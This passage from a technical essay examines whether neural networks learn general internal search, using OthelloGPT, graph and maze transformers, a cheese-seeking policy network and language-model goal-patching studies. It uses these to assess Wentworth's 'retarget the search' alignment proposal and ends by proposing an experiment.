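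Other neurons detect patterns of discs that make a particular move legal. Lin and colleagues counted 1,036 such patterns and found neurons in layers 4 to 6 that detected 75% of them very accurately (F1 score above 0.99). Switching off a pattern neuron in layers 3 to 6 lowered the probability of the corresponding move by an average of 1.5% and hardly affected other moves. Switching one off in the last layer raised the move's probability by 15%, so those neurons apparently suppress moves.

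Lin and colleagues conclude that the network probably uses a bag of independent heuristics, but they can't rule out that it also learned a single compact algorithm. Singh and colleagues later found that small decision trees described 913 of the 2,048 neurons in layer 5 well. For squares outside the middle of the board, they switched off the neurons for one pattern and measured how often the move's probability fell below 1% of its original value. It did so in 7.7% of cases where that pattern made the move legal, and in 0.8% where a different pattern did. These neurons therefore matter, but the network usually has other ways to recognize the move.

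A model that relies on a large number of patterns could still be implementing an algorithm. A short program can list all 1,036 patterns by going through every square, every direction, and every number of opposing discs that fits on the board. The neurons might therefore implement one rule, written out separately for each part of the board, although their incomplete coverage suggests something less systematic.

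The architecture may not allow a neater solution. A commenter on Lin and colleagues' post points out that the network can't start from the previous move's finished board, because it computes that board only in a late layer, by which point the current board must be finished too.

OthelloGPT also has no need to search, because it predicts legal moves rather than good ones, and whether a move is legal depends only on the current board. The case shows that many imperfect rules can together keep track of a game, but it isn't direct evidence about search.

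### What fitted rules lack

Even if heuristics can make up a search, a collection of rules fitted to one kind of problem may lack what makes search general. Search works out an answer for the problem at hand, while a fixed rule has to suit every problem it will be used on. Hubinger and colleagues illustrate the difference with a simple model. Suppose there are *N* kinds of problem, each needing a completely different strategy, and training can apply *P* bits of optimization in total, where each bit halves the number of strategies still in the running. Giving the network the ability to do *x* bits of optimization itself uses up *f*(*x*) of these. The optimization applied to each problem is then:

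> (*P* − *f*(*x*)) / *N* + *x*

For example, let *P* be 1,000 and *f*(*x*) be 100*x*. Devoting all of *P* to search provides 10 bits for each kind of problem, however many kinds there are. Tuned rules alone provide 100 bits for each of ten kinds, but only 1 bit for each of 1,000 kinds. More varied problems therefore favor search. But the model leaves out rules like the climb in a tree, which works on every tree without comparing alternatives.

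Hubinger and colleagues also expect pressure to compute quickly to work against search, because it favors heuristics worked out in advance. A fixed number of layers may have a similar effect within a forward pass.

OthelloGPT offers some evidence that fitted rules can be fragile. *From States to Dynamics* (Cao, Hindupur and Ba, 2026) found that the total probability the network gives to illegal moves stays low but rises over the game, to about 7% near the end. The paper also cites Vafa and colleagues, who studied a version trained on real championship games. That version produced mostly invalid games when they replaced even a small share of its moves with other legal ones, and it sometimes predicted different moves for the same board, depending on the moves that led to it.

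A system can fail on some problems and still be searching, because a search program with too little memory also fails on large graphs. Whether the failures count against search depends on which problems the system fails on. If a network handles every kind of graph up to a certain distance between nodes, it may fail beyond that distance only because it runs out of layers. But distance can't explain why Ye and colleagues' network failed on cliques, where connected nodes are only one edge apart. That network had learned a rule that suited random graphs.

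The path-merging network trained on lookaheads up to 12 falls between these cases. Its method is general in form, but the lookaheads it can handle depend on the training data, and it failed on searches that it had enough layers to complete.

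## Giving a learned path-finder a new goal

If a network has a general procedure for reaching goals, changing only the goal should send it somewhere else. Wentworth's *How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment* (2022) proposes to use this to make AI systems pursue what people want. The strategy, "Just Retarget the Search", has three steps:

1. Find the system's internal concept for the intended target, such as what the user wants.
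2. Find its internal search process.
3. Rewire the search so that it takes this concept as its goal.

This would solve the problem of systems learning an unintended goal during training. It would not settle which goal to give them, and Wentworth doesn't consider the strategy robust enough to try on a superintelligence.

### Two premises

The first premise is that the system has a usable internal concept of the target. *The Pointer Resolution Problem* objects that systems learn concepts only as precisely as training requires, so the right concept might exist but be too imprecise to serve as a search target. Experiments on path-finding networks can't test this premise, because every possible goal is a node with its own token.

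The second premise is that the system contains a general-purpose search with a separate slot for the goal. In the comments on Wentworth's post, one critic doubts this because efficient search depends on estimates made for a particular goal. The classical method A*, for example, ranks states like this:

> priority of a state = cost of reaching it + estimated cost from there to the goal

If someone changes the goal but not the estimates, the search still heads toward the old goal. Wentworth replies that a system can generate estimates for any goal by relaxing the problem. For example, ignoring the walls of a maze gives the straight-line distance as an estimate for any two points. Another commenter says the chess program Stockfish could in principle search for ways to have as many pawns as possible, but its rules for judging who is winning would be useless for that.

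In the tree network of Brinkmann and colleagues, the deduction heads can climb from any node, but the leaf-avoiding rule suits the trees the network was trained on.

### Four tests on the example tree

"Giving the network a new goal" can mean several things, some much harder than others. The table lists four tests, with a prediction for each based on the tree circuit. The first test is the task the network trained on, but for the other three the table gives only predictions, not results.

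| Test | Example | Right first step from R | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Name another leaf in the prompt | Z instead of G | X | Pass |
| 2. Overwrite the goal inside the network | The prompt names G, but Z replaces it after layer 1 | X | Pass |
| 3. Ask for a new kind of goal | The inner node D | A | Probably pass, but perhaps not stop at D |
| 4. Change the objective | Take the longest route | A | Fail |

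If the new goal is another leaf, Z, the climb from Z finds Y in layer 2 and X in layer 3, so the network has the answer before its last layer. Switching back to G is harder because G is seven edges from R, so the network needs its registers.

After layer 1, the final position holds R and G. If Z replaces G there, layer 2 should find Y→Z instead of F→G and climb the other branch. Replacing G alone after layer 2 would be too late, because the position then also holds F, and layer 3 continues from F. The overwrite also lasts for only one forward pass, because when the network runs again after writing X, its first head copies G from the prompt into the new position. Changing the registers would not help, since their chains don't depend on the goal.

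The new goal could be an inner node, such as D. Brinkmann and colleagues trained their network only with leaves as goals, but every node number was a leaf in some of the trees, so the network has learned to read all of them as goals. D is only four edges from R, and the climb should reach A in layer 4. The rule for avoiding leaves does no harm, because no leaf lies on the path to an inner node.

Two things could still go wrong. Every path in training ended at a leaf, which has no outgoing edges, so layer 2 never had to distinguish the edge into the goal from an edge out of it. With D as the goal, the head might attend to D→E instead of C→D and waste a layer, though its weights suggest that it matches the targets of edges, which makes this less likely. The network might also continue past D to E, since no path in training stopped at a node with outgoing edges.

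A tree has only one route between any two nodes, so testing a new objective requires an extra edge. Adding Z→G to the example gives two routes from R to G, one with seven edges through A and one with four through X. A path-finder told to take the longest route, or to avoid Z, must go to A first.

The circuit has no way to represent either request. Its 35-token vocabulary contains two names per node and three punctuation marks, but no token for "longest" or "avoid". Nothing in the circuit compares the lengths of routes, and with two edges leading into G, the layer-2 head would probably mix up F and Z. Someone could find the longest route with another program and guide the network along it, but that program would be doing the search.

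### Goal patching in graph networks

The 2023 hackathon report by Sheshadri and colleagues comes closest to the second test in a transformer trained on graphs. Copying the vector at the goal's position between runs with different goals had a large effect only before the first layer, where the vector contains just the token and its position. The swap is therefore the same as naming another leaf in the prompt. Copying the vector at the branching node after the first layer is a real overwrite, but it replaces everything at that position, which in later layers includes part of the climb or even the answer. The researchers reported changes in the difference between two logits, not how often the network reached the new goal.

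No later study appears to have measured that success rate in a graph-trained transformer or run the third or fourth test on one.

### Editing the map of a maze

*Understanding Search in Transformers*, a research project page on small transformers, lists retargeting their internal search as an aim. The interventions in *Transformers Use Causal World Models in Maze-Solving Tasks* instead change the network's representation of the maze.

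The study used two transformers, nicknamed Stan and Terry, which solved 96.6% and 94.3% of mazes respectively. Each had six layers and about 19 million parameters. The researchers switched the feature for each possible connection between neighboring cells on or off in 200 examples and checked whether the network changed its path accordingly.

Adding a connection worked better than removing one. In Stan, adding one worked in 35% of cases, while removing one never worked because Stan already failed on mazes with that many connections in the prompt.

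Someone would need to remove connections from a network's map to make the network avoid a place without giving it a new objective. In the extended example tree, deleting Z→G would make the network go through A. It would still be heading for G, so this would not pass the fourth test.

*Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes a similar workaround in a non-transformer network that plays Sokoban. The researchers steered the network onto a longer route by adding vectors to its internal state. One vector marked squares on the short route as places the player would never enter, and another pointed toward the start of the long route. The researchers chose the route themselves, so they changed the network's plan but not its objective.

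### Moving the cheese

The most detailed attempt to overwrite a goal also used a different kind of network. *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023) studied an image-processing convolutional network with 3.5 million parameters. Other researchers had trained it by reinforcement learning to reach a piece of cheese that was always in the 5 × 5 squares at the top right of a maze.

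About halfway through the network, the activations form 128 channels, each a 16 × 16 grid of numbers. Eleven of these channels tracked the position of the cheese. Mini and colleagues picked a target location and set the activation at that position in one of the eleven channels to a high value. The network often went to the target, though they had changed only one of the layer's 32,768 activations.

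They measured success by how likely the network was to take the direct path to the chosen square:

> score = (probability of step 1 × … × probability of step *n*)<sup>1/*n*</sup>

On 13 × 13 mazes without cheese, editing one channel gave an average per-step probability of 0.647 over all squares, and editing all eleven gave 0.695. These probabilities compound, so at 0.647 per step the network would complete a ten-step path without a detour only about 1% of the time, although it could still arrive by other moves. Moving the actual cheese worked better than either edit, so the network must have had other ways of tracking it.

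In another test, Mini and colleagues replaced the eleven channels with their values from a different maze. At squares where the routes to the cheese and the corner divide, the swap changed the most likely move in 40% of 200 mazes when the cheese was in a different place in the second maze, and in 11% when it was in the same place. The 40% isn't a success rate, because the right move doesn't always change when the cheese moves. The 11% suggests that the channels also carry other information.

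The edit worked less well for squares far from the route to the top-right corner. The network had apparently learned to head for that corner as well as for the cheese. In about 5,200 mazes where it had to choose between them, it reached the cheese 71% of the time. These mazes are also a mild version of the third test, since the cheese was in places it never occupied during training. Overwriting the cheese's position doesn't remove the network's tendency to head for the corner, which is a problem for any strategy that assumes a single goal slot.

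### Overwriting goals in language models

In *Goal Encoding in LLMs*, Sen Sharma, Todd and colleagues (2026) also applied the second test to a large language model, Qwen-2.5-Coder-32B, an open model with 64 layers. They used programming tasks with two to four parts, such as checking a list for palindromes, and looked for attention heads whose output, copied from a prompt in one programming language, made the model start the same operation in another language. They found 122 such heads in layers 28 to 55.

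Copying the combined output of these heads from Python into an unrelated C++ program made the model carry out the copied operation about 87% of the time on average, and 96% from the best position. Another language model judged the results and counted partial implementations as successes. Like a goal, the vector therefore specifies what to do but not the exact code.

But the model didn't depend on these heads alone. When Sen Sharma and colleagues prevented the 122 heads from reading the task, the model still mostly did the right operation, and performance fell sharply only when they did this to 250 heads. They also propose that the model keeps rereading its goal from the prompt instead of carrying it forward from token to token. If so, a single overwrite would not last, just as in the tree network. They could redirect the model partway through an operation by controlling what the goal heads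 read.

Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, tested GPT-OSS-20B, an open reasoning model, on grids that it had to cross one move at a time. Probes trained on the model's activations decoded a rough map of the grid, including the approximate positions of the model and the goal. The model's moves were broadly consistent with this map. After the model had reasoned about its move, its activations contained less information about the layout and more about the next move. Overwriting the encoded goal position is therefore a natural way to try to give the model a new goal, but probes alone can't show that this would redirect it.

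The same model handled a new task structure well when the prompt described it. It reached the goal every time in grids where it first had to fetch a key to open a door. But when the researchers removed the door, it still picked up the useless key in 17% of runs. A prompt can thus give a language model a new kind of goal, probably because the model's training was so varied, but old associations still influence what the model does.

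### What passing and failing would mean

Passing the first test is weak evidence of generality, because a memorized table of routes to every goal would pass too. The second test adds less evidence than it seems to, because a table would respond in the same way. Any network that reads its goal from the prompt has to store that information somewhere, and copying enough of it from another prompt puts the network in the state that prompt would have produced. Similarly, swapping Texas for California redirected a lookup but didn't show that the model could search.

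A network that passes the third test has done something its training didn't directly reward. A failure is harder to interpret, because the procedure might work only when the goal is a leaf, or it might be general but receive the goal in a form that later layers can't use.

Failing the fourth test is even weaker evidence against search if training never included a way to state the objective. An ordinary breadth-first search program still counts as search, even though it can find a shortest route to any node but can't be told to find the longest. Wentworth's strategy requires more than the ability to accept a new target node, since "what the user wants" is not just another node in a graph.

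### An experiment to separate the explanations

A suitable experiment would train two copies of a small transformer on the same number of directed graphs with several routes to each goal. Every prompt would include a token for the objective. The narrow copy would be trained only on "reach" with leaves as goals. The broad copy would also be trained on "reach" with inner nodes and "avoid this node" with leaves, but never on "avoid" with an inner node.

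The researchers would then freeze the narrow copy's weights and train just one new vector, for the token "avoid". This is retargeting in the strict sense, because only the representation of the goal changes. If the narrow copy then avoided the named node on new graphs, its procedure must already have been general enough, and it lacked only an input to trigger it. The control would be an untrained network with the same single trainable vector. The broad copy would be tested on the combination missing from its training.

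| Narrow copy with the new vector | Broad copy on the new combination | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Succeeds | Either result | The narrow copy's procedure was general, but its input was not |
| Fails | Succeeds | Narrow training produced a narrow procedure |
| Fails | Fails | Networks of this size don't learn a general procedure from this training |

The researchers should count a path only if it is complete, since the network can often look successful by guessing the first step. They should also keep every route within the distance the network's layers can cover, because even a general procedure would fail on longer routes.
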